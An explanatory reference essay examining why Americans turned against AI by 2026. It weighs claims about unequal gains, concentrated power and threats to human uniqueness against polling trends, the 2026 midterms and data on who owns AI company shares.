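# Why AI Provokes Public Backlash: Unequal Power, Unequal Gains and the Place of Humans

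## What is the argument about power, gains and human centrality?

AI backlash is widespread negative opinion of artificial intelligence together with action against it, such as protesting, blocking building projects, refusing to use AI, or voting against it. It became a visible force in American politics in 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass audience. Explanations tend to focus on who gets the money, who makes the decisions, or what happens to people's sense of themselves when a machine can write and draw.

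Any explanation of the backlash has to account for people using AI more and more while disliking it. Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge collected some of the polling in an April 2026 essay quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2026). In an NBC News poll, nearly two thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the previous month, but AI had a worse favourability score than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Generation Z uses AI the most and feels worst about it. The early internet had the opposite pattern. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman points to a 1999 Pew Research Center survey in which views of computers and technology were extremely positive, especially among people already online.

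Some people who dislike AI use it because they have little choice. Krugman notes that many employers press their staff to use it and that Google added AI to its search engine without letting people opt out, so user counts include many reluctant users. But many people freely choose to use ChatGPT and still view AI negatively, and an explanation has to account for them.

### Attitude, importance and action

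"Backlash" covers three things that can change separately. Attitude is what people tell pollsters they think. Importance, which political scientists call salience, is how much the issue affects how they vote, and action is what they do about it.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who reports on the culture of the AI industry, wrote in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue among US voters. It may have risen from a low base, so most voters may still care more about prices. Adrian Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, counts 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion together, that locals blocked or stalled in 2025. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The same month a councilman in Indiana who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading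 "NO DATA CENTERS". Such actions can be the work of a handful of attackers or a few hundred determined residents, so they are poor evidence of what the median American thinks.

People's motives are also hard to infer from their actions. A resident who opposes a data centre may be worried about her electricity bill and have no view on AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the fight over data centres obscures what they see as the larger issue, the concentration of power in AI companies. Sun thinks the protests are already about power, because most people know nobody at an AI company and use whatever leverage they can find.

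### Three claims

The argument this reference examines is really three claims, and people who hold one need not hold the others.

1. The gains claim: the returns from AI go mainly to its owners, builders and early users, the costs fall on others, and the benefits reach everyone else slowly.
2. The power claim: a few companies and officials decide how to build and use AI, while most of those affected have no say.
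3. The centrality claim: people believe that humans hold a special place, above all because of their intelligence and creativity, and they resent AI because it undermines that belief.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that AI's gains are unequal. The industrial revolutions, he writes, gave ordinary people cheap clothing and cookware, and later sewing machines, indoor plumbing and bicycles. AI's benefits are harder to see. During a few weeks off for his wedding, he used it only for search and creative work, such as the seating chart, and a patient whose family doctor prescribes a new miracle cure is unlikely to thank OpenAI for it. Knowledge workers, whose work he puts at roughly half of the US economy, meanwhile have a tool he compares to electricity, so he calls today's AI "primarily a tool to serve the elite". He expects the technology and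 its benefits to take about fifty years to spread from first users to the whole population. He compares this to Engels' pause, the period from 1790 to 1840 when British output per head grew rapidly and working-class wages stagnated. Lambert wants AI to go ahead, but he says that if such a period comes next, those who do not benefit are right to push back.

The argument about power comes mainly from Sun, who coined the term AI populism for a view she met among activists and lobbyists. She defines it as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a normal technology. AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto an unwilling public for the sake of layoffs and surveillance. It doesn't matter to them whether they find ChatGPT useful or whether driverless taxis are a bit safer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice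 organisation, Sun distinguished them from AI safety researchers, who worry about the technical properties of the systems. The populists have an older worry about wealthy people gathering control, which they now apply to AI.

The programmer Stephen Diehl reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*. He thinks a decade of disappointments, from social media to cryptocurrency, had already exhausted the public's patience, and that people now suspect a "techno-elite" of building AI to concentrate power and wealth for itself. He adds that artists and writers have a particular grievance because companies trained their models on creative work, often without consent or payment, and then talked about automating the creators' jobs.

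Benjamin Bratton makes the centrality claim most clearly, in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*. A theorist at the University of California, San Diego, he calls AI a "Copernican trauma", a blow to human self-importance like the discovery that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and he thinks people may be angry less at what AI does than at what it means. The journal article *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026) also places AI in a line of such blows, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. But Bratton's subjects are mostly Western critics, academics and policy people, and he says his stages are a typology, not a psychological diagnosis. Whether ordinary survey respondents feel anything similar will remain an open question until someone asks them.

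Not everyone sorts the causes this way. Krugman's June 2026 essay has five, which he regards as reinforcing one another:

- The companies selling AI told the public that it would do terrible things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.
- Many workers and consumers feel that others are forcing AI on them.
- Data centres are a highly visible reminder of its costs in land, electricity, water and pollution.
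- Tech companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT appeared.
- People link AI with tech oligarchs and with the concentration of wealth and power at the top.

In September, Krugman (2026) added in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* that the technology does hardly anything for regular Americans, since the spending boom creates so few jobs. This is almost exactly the claim about unequal gains. Of the other reasons on his list, forced use fits the claim about power, and the oligarchs fit both power and gains. The industry's warnings and the earlier loss of trust fit none of the three claims, so they compete with the whole argument as explanations for the backlash. His list does not include human uniqueness.

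Wooldridge's column comes closest to joining all three claims. He argues that economic revolutions breed grievance because they disrupt established ways, make a few people exceedingly rich and take away ordinary people's sense of agency, and that AI does all this faster than anything before it. He calls agency the largest problem. He suggests that few things are more infuriating than hearing from a chatbot that one's work is not good enough, or more dehumanising than learning that one's child was collateral damage in an AI-guided strike. But these are complaints about letting machines make decisions about people. Someone who thinks humans are nothing special could also make them, so his point about agency is closer to the claim about power than to the one about human centrality.

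Concerns about power, gains and the place of humans appear together in documents that object to AI rather than explain why others do. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of principles that the Future of Life Institute organised, opens by describing a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs, with power gathering in unaccountable institutions. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, warns of wider inequality, weaker democracy and damage to what it means to be human, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). A church or a campaign can list every objection it considers sound, so these documents don't show that each objection moves the public.

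### The illustrator

Sun remarks that talk of aggregate consumer surplus is little comfort to an illustrator who is losing her job. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

Suppose an illustrator sells 40 pictures a year at $500 each. An image generator appears that costs next to nothing, and all 40 clients switch to it and are just as happy with the results. She loses $20,000 and they save $20,000. Another 400 people, who would each have paid $50 for a picture but never $500, now make their own, which is worth a further $20,000 to them. Consumer surplus has risen by $40,000. After subtracting her loss, an economist would correctly find that society as a whole is $20,000 better off, even though the illustrator can't pay her rent.

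If the gains claim is right, she resents losing the $20,000 and seeing other people benefit from her loss, including the generator's owners once they begin to charge. If the power claim is right, she resents that nobody asked her. The company may have trained the generator on her pictures without permission, her clients switched in an afternoon, and she had no union to bargain for her. Sun contrasts this with twentieth-century factories, where managers who wanted to bring in machines often had to negotiate with union leaders and tie wages to the higher output.

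If the centrality claim is right, money and the lack of consultation are secondary for an illustrator who thought of drawing as something only a person could do and as what made her who she was. *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, a Digital Native newsletter essay by a startup investor, describes a graphic designer in this position. She built her identity around beautiful animations, and software can now make "better" pictures in seconds.

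Illustrators probably resent the unequal power, the unequal gains and the loss of human centrality all at once, so their complaints alone can't show which matters most. Hypothetical cases that change one thing at a time can help separate these causes. One illustrator might receive $20,000 a year from the image generator's profits but have no say in how her pictures are used. Another might be able to veto the use of her pictures but receive no money. A third might draw every evening but never have sold a picture, so she has no income to lose. If she is as bitter as a professional, lost income cannot be the main cause.

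### What each claim predicts

If gains matter, people across a population should be more hostile to AI when they believe others will profit from it, even if they find it useful, and less hostile when companies or governments share the profits. Sun quotes a similar view from the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, that workers resist machines that cut their incomes. Sun says, half joking, that a big gold cheque in the post with the names of Trump and OpenAI on it would do a lot of good.

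However, the way gains are shared may matter. Sun also reports that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, polls very badly because most Americans want to work. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans in which respondents did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. So if one scheme for sharing the money fails to calm people, that does not refute the claim about gains, because they may not want that kind of gain.

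If unequal power is a cause of the backlash, even satisfied users of AI should be hostile, because their objection isn't about usefulness. Giving people a real say should then reduce the hostility even if the decision stays the same, while a consultation that everyone knows is for show should have no effect. This follows from what psychologists call procedural fairness, the idea that people judge whether a decision was made fairly, with a voice for those affected, separately from whether they like the outcome.

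Sun complicated her own position when her interviewer asked why material benefits would win over people who do not care how useful AI is. She answered that mistrust of the elite itself grows out of inequality of wealth. If she is right, power and gains are much less separate than the list above suggests, and giving people money would ease both grievances. Only a test that offers people money without a say, or a say without money, can distinguish the two.

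If concern about human centrality contributes to hostility toward AI, that hostility should be strongest among people who believe humans are unique, and it should persist even when the gains are shared fairly. It should be stronger toward AI that paints or consoles than toward AI that schedules lorries. It should also grow as models improve, because each new ability takes away something people thought was theirs alone.

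AI use is rising while public opinion of it remains poor, but this doesn't show which of the three claims is right, because each is consistent with it. If the gains claim is right, people use AI because it helps them a little and dislike it because it helps somebody else enormously. If the power claim is right, their dislike has nothing to do with how helpful AI is. If the centrality claim is right, its helpfulness is part of what offends people.

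### How to read the polls

Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from surveys, and a few habits of reading save a lot of trouble.

The best surveys use a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from the population. The error from chance alone is then roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ in either direction for a sample of $n$ people, or about three percentage points for 1,000 people. An opt-in panel is a pool that anyone can join, usually online and often for small payments. Pollsters reweight its answers to match the population by age, sex, education and so on, but they can't fully correct for the panel's bias towards people who like filling in online forms, which is a problem when the questions are about AI.

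The share who take neither side also matters when reading a poll. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood, 14 percent would support one and 29 percent did neither. A campaigner can correctly say that opponents outnumber supporters four to one, while a developer can correctly say that 43 percent are not opposed.

Poll results also depend on wording and sponsorship. In the poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80 percent of voters chose keeping humans in charge, with "strong oversight, clear limits, and corporate accountability", while 10 percent chose fast, lightly regulated development. The campaign wrote its own principles into the first option, and few people would oppose accountability, so the result is better evidence of which phrases Americans like than of what they would give up to see those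 principles adopted.

A survey might find that people who expect AI to enrich a few are also the most hostile to it, but that correlation wouldn't show what causes the hostility. The expectation may produce it, or people who already dislike AI may readily believe any charge against it. A third factor may also produce both. Amodei suggests one in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, where he attributes the public's view of AI to a decades-old crisis of trust in companies, governments and the tech industry. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, because it partly excuses the industry's warnings, but he could still be right.

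Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause. Researchers randomly assign people to read, for example, that AI companies will share their profits with the public or that they will keep them, then ask everyone the same questions about AI. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be equally trusting to begin with, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. However, reading a paragraph for five minutes can change an opinion much less than losing a job can over a year.

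## How negative is public opinion about AI, and when did it turn?

More Americans have a negative view of AI than a positive one. The best surveys all show this, however pollsters word the question, but the gap ranges from 15 to 43 percentage points. Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an essay for Our World in Data.

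Three of the pollsters offered a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asked in *Americans Cool Toward AI* whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in *Artificial Intelligence* how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years, on a scale from very positive to very negative with "equal" at the midpoint.

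The Quinnipiac and Ipsos questions offered no middle answer. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked by telephone whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Ipsos's poll for ABC News and The Washington Post asked whether AI is good or bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

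| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative % | Middle % | Positive % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488, mostly online | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup with Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270, online | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320, online | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397, telephone | 55 | none | 34 |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Post | 9–13 October | 2,545, online | 57 | none | 42 |

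When a question offers a middle option, between 35 and 52 percent of people choose it. Positive answers average 38 percent on questions without a middle option and 12 percent on questions with one, while negative answers average 56 percent without and 43 percent with. The middle option therefore seems to draw about twice as many people from the positive side as from the negative. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ in other ways, but it suggests that many people who call AI good when they have to pick a side don't feel strongly about it. In the Ipsos poll, 17 percent called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2 percent "extremely" good.

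People who answer in the middle may be both excited and concerned rather than indifferent. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, and 35 percent of Americans were at least somewhat excited while 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent felt both.

Wording matters just as much for extreme risks. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, 33 percent told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. These results are compatible because people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

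Opinion is more lopsided on speed. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But people distinguish between uses. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life across its two 2026 surveys, and in medical research 57 percent expected a positive impact and 16 percent a negative one. In the other 12 areas more people expected harm than benefit, by 7 points for government services, 21 for the creative arts and 63 for privacy.

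### Polls that come out nearly even

Roser left out opt-in panels, which produce some of the most favorable results. Blue Rose Research, which advises Democrats, reports a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. In that survey, 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent were pessimistic. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, only 18 percent were optimistic, while 39 percent were pessimistic and 29 percent were not sure.

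The wording probably explains the 26-point difference in optimism. Someone who expects AI to keep getting better could call herself optimistic about its "future development" while dreading its effect on society. On the question about society, 43 percent also took neither side, compared with 15 percent on the question about future development. The even split is real, but it comes from the milder question about future development.

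On the milder question, 18-to-34-year-olds were the most optimistic age group, at 47 percent to 36, but young adults are among the most negative in the probability surveys. I would trust the probability surveys here. Roser's example of how badly opt-in polls can go wrong also involves young adults. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a probability sample.

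Two other polls also come out close. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35 percent agree that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37 percent disagree and 27 percent do neither. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, which would raise the first figure. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked in December 2025 whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America, and the answers split 41 to 40. Naming ChatGPT draws attention to a product many people choose to use, and away from data centres and layoffs. Overall, the public is clearly negative on most questions and evenly split on the most gently worded ones.

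### One jump, then a plateau

Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement over AI six times since 2021, so its surveys are the best record of when opinion turned. The last four columns, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned % | Equally both % | More excited % | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
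|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and early August 2023, when the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. It has stayed within two points of its new level since. Each survey has a margin of error of about two points, so the last four readings are indistinguishable.

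A change in wording can't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it had dropped both by December 2022, so the surveys on either side of the jump used the same question. Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release and got almost the same answers as the year before, so the release had no immediate effect.

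Concern about AI rose almost all at once, at a time when, by Gottfried and colleagues' figures, only 18 percent of adults had used ChatGPT. This is hard to explain with any theory in which resentment builds gradually. If people had turned against AI because they watched a few companies get rich, concern should have kept climbing after 2023, when most of the money was still to come. Most of the newly concerned must have formed their view from what they heard about AI, and they could have resented gains they expected others to make, but not gains they had already seen.

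The plateau also counts against the version of the centrality claim in which concern grows as models improve, because models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. The figures would better fit a single shock, when people learned that a machine can write at all. The power claim fits a plateau more easily, since most people who had no say in 2023 still had none in 2026, but it doesn't explain why opinion changed when it did.

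Concern may have deepened during the plateau without changing Pew's results, because its question has only three answers and doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was a little uneasy in 2023 and is furious now would have given the same answer both times.

Pollsters who ask whether AI does more harm or good have found more movement. In Gallup's surveys, the share saying it does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Napolitan News Service found a similar pattern among registered voters, who split 35 to 34 on whether AI programs were good for America in June 2023, 48 to 28 in favour in July 2025, and evenly that December. Quinnipiac has only two readings, but they also show opinion worsening. The share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March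 2026, while the share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell from 18 percent to 11.

Public opinion seems to have turned against AI twice. The first turn came in early 2023, when people became concerned about AI. Over the next two years, some of them decided that it was doing less harm than they had feared, but that improvement in opinion disappeared between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Growing resentment more plausibly explains the second turn than the first. Even so, Gallup's 2026 figure is no higher than its 2023 figure, so the second turn may have only returned opinion to its 2023 level.

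The decline in public opinion of AI may also have paused. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July 2026, and the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points, so opposition to data centres can grow even when opinion of AI stays about the same.

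### Young adults, Democrats and women

Pew's national figure plateaued because age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 42 percent to 55 percent, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 percent to 47 percent. People over 65 were 19 points more likely than people under 30 to be mainly concerned in 2023, but only 4 points more likely in 2026.

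In Gallup's polls, the share who think AI does more harm than good has risen more steeply among adults under 30, from 30 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. If resentment is growing steadily in any group, it is this one. Young adults have also become much more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs. In the Ipsos poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. But Quinnipiac's telephone poll found little difference between Generation Z and the baby boomers, who were almost equally likely to be very concerned (35 and 39 percent) and to be excited (35 and 34 percent).

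Between 2023 and 2026, a Republican lead in concern about AI of about 13 points became a Democratic lead of 7, while the national figure stayed flat. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. The Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2025), while the Democratic share had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023. By 2026, according to Roser's essay, the shares were 49 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats.

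Some of this is probably ordinary partisanship. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gives Republicans a reason to like AI more, and Democrats a reason to like it less, that has little to do with the technology itself. But partisanship can't explain all of it, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. Ipsos found the same divide in October 2026, when 63 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, independents were the most hostile group, with 64 percent unfavourable, compared with 61 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of women without a college degree (Fox News, 2026).

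Women are more negative than men in every poll that reports the difference. In Quinnipiac's survey, 44 percent of women were very concerned about AI, compared with 32 percent of men, and 31 percent of women were at least somewhat excited, compared with 40 percent of men. Even on Blue Rose's friendlier question, men leaned optimistic by 10 points and women leaned pessimistic by 3.

Excitement about AI varies with income much more than concern does. Quinnipiac found that 29 percent of people in households earning under $50,000 were excited about AI, compared with 52 percent of those in households earning over $200,000. About four in five people in both groups were concerned. Richer people seem to see more benefit for themselves in AI.

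### More use, no warmer opinion

As chatbot use grew, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI did not move. Pew found that 33 percent of adults had used an AI chatbot in 2024 and that 49 percent used one in February 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, while in 2026 it asked everyone whether they use one. Since a single try counted in 2024, the real growth may be larger. ChatGPT use rose from 18 percent of adults in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, and about a quarter of adults now use some chatbot every day.

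Yet people who use AI more like it more. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, while 9 percent expected it to help. Among light users, 40 percent expected harm and 14 percent expected help. Heavy users, who had used it many times or almost daily, were evenly split, with 29 percent expecting harm and 29 percent expecting help.

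Public opinion of AI has not improved as chatbots have spread, which suggests that using AI does not make people like it. More likely, enthusiasts took up AI first and used it most, and people who adopted it later already had doubts. But no survey described here followed the same people from before they first used a chatbot to well after, so using AI may still improve people's opinion of it while something else worsens everyone's.

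Familiarity with AI seems to strengthen both excitement and concern. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were excited about it and 50 percent were very concerned, compared with 12 and 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

The common remark that the young use AI most and like it least is only partly right. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57 percent to 28). But in Annenberg's summer survey, 46 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were heavy users, compared with 37 percent of those under 30. The sample included only 213 people under 30, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the youngest adults use AI most.

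Annenberg's two surveys also show that AI use can fall. Between late winter and summer of 2026, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. Summer holidays from school and work may explain much of the change, but it would take a survey next winter to tell.

### Bad for society, less bad for me

People are more pessimistic about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years, 40 percent expected a negative impact on society and 16 percent a positive one, while 31 percent expected a negative impact on themselves and 23 percent a positive one. The Ipsos poll, which offered no middle answer, found the same gap. In that poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent good, but 50 percent called it good for themselves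 and 49 percent bad. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which half of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life and 37 percent thought it was good for society.

Opinion about AI looks largely sociotropic, political scientists' term for judgments based on the state of the country instead of one's own circumstances. Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, for instance, but only 30 percent of workers in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. This counts against the simplest form of the gains claim, in which people dislike AI because they themselves are losing out. It doesn't count against another form, in which people who are doing fine object that others will lose while a few grow rich.

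People know their own lives at first hand and society mostly through the news, so part of the gap between what they expect AI to do to each may come from what they read. The gap is smaller among adults under 30, whose opinions are moving fastest, but only in the sense that they are pessimistic about both. In that group, 48 percent expected AI to harm society and 37 percent expected it to harm them, both higher shares than in any older group.

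### How much voters care

A large majority can dislike AI without basing their votes on it. In early 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose's polling, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The November midterm elections were the first real test of how much that rise affected voting, and poll answers on this depend heavily on how the pollster asked.

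Hardly anyone names AI as the most important issue. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In a post-election survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1 percent, its founder said at a Newsweek webinar (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). By contrast, about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

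AI looks far more important when people can rate each issue separately. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects the election-day results. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23 percent who chose "crucial". *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that over half of voters considered data centres a major factor. But voters rate many issues this highly. On the same NBC question, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living and 74 percent the war in Iran.

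An experiment by the firm TrueDot helps to explain the difference. In late October, it surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half *whether* those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said that data centres influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer the lower number, but because TrueDot assigned people at random, the 24-point gap is good evidence that the "how much" question inflates the answer. Neither figure is the true one, because people often give some credit to whatever they are asked about and often take an easy "no" when they are offered it.

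Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, thinks the 3 percent understates concern about data centres. He points out that practically nobody would have named them in 2024, and that because voters' main worry about them is electricity prices, some of their anger would show up in polls under the cost of living. Lundry instead calls it an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see and vote against. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres, at 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI.

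The campaign results don't settle the question. Lundry points to candidates who ran against data centres and won, such as Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race, while Britschgi concedes that Democrats whose ads featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't. He suggests that by November candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart.

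Nearly all of these questions were about data centres, alone or together with AI, so we can't learn much from them about how many people base their vote on AI itself. Cygnal's 1 percent comes closest to measuring that. Yet when Cygnal asked the same voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

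## Are the gains from AI really going to a few?

Some of the gains are concentrated, but AI produces at least four kinds, and they go to different people. Gains from rising company values go mostly to the richest tenth of households, and a small number of AI staff get very high pay. Firms that use AI well become more productive, and their owners, workers and customers may all get some of that gain. Ordinary users get consumer surplus (value beyond what they pay), which depends much more on how often they use a chatbot than on how rich they are.

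The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, makes the much broader claim that AI's benefits go to companies, "not to workers or the public at large". That is close to true of the financial gains so far, but it leaves out the value people get from using the tools.

### Who owns the companies

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press reported as the largest initial public offering ever. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares in total, so the public bought only about one in eighteen. The rest stayed with earlier shareholders, such as founders, staff and big backers like Amazon and Google.

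The AI Now Institute put Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in early 2025. Some of the later rise is new money that investors put into the company, but most of the gain came while the company was private, when ordinary savers couldn't buy its shares. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026 and made him the world's first trillionaire, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026).

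A company's value depends on the profits investors expect, though, and many AI companies have yet to earn them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), a working paper, notes that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. If the profits never come, the biggest losses will fall on the shareholders who have gained the most. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

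Most of the other large AI companies are already on the stock market, so anyone with an index fund owns a little of them. But share ownership was very unequal long before ChatGPT. The top 1 percent of American households by wealth held 42.7 percent of all shares and mutual funds in 1989, 52.4 percent in 2019 and 49.6 percent in early 2024, according to *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* in FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

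According to FRED, the top 1 percent's share of stocks and funds has risen a little since ChatGPT's release, from 48.9 percent at the end of 2022 to about 51 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but it is still below its 2019 level. The value of these holdings has risen much more. The next 9 percent of households, for example, held $12.6 trillion of stocks and funds at the end of 2022 and $24.0 trillion in June 2026, according to FRED. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Josh Bivens of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute attributes about 50 to 60 percent of the growth in stocks since 2022 to AI-related companies.

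This also explains how the richest 1 percent can hold a smaller share of stocks than in 2019 but a larger share of all wealth. When stocks grow relative to houses and savings accounts, total wealth shifts towards the people who own stocks. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). The top 1 percent now hold 32.5 percent of all household wealth, the most in Fed records going back to 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026).

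### Dividing up a trillion dollars

If AI companies gained $1 trillion in value, and American households owned them in the same proportions as they own all shares and funds, the richest tenth would gain about $873 billion and the bottom half about $11 billion. In the third quarter of 2025 the top 1 percent held $28.3 trillion in shares and funds, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, and the next 9 percent held $20.3 trillion. Together they held 87.3 percent of the total, which was therefore about $55.7 trillion. The next 40 percent of households held 11.6 percent, and the bottom half held 1.1 percent.

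The top 0.1 percent of households hold about $28 trillion of wealth of all kinds, an average of more than $200 million each, according to *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026). Dividing the total by the average gives slightly fewer than 140,000 households in the top 0.1 percent, and so roughly 135 million in the country.

| Households | Share of stocks and funds | Gain for the group | Average per household |
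|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50.9% | $509 billion | $377,000 |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | $364 billion | $30,000 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $116 billion | $2,100 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $11 billion | $160 |

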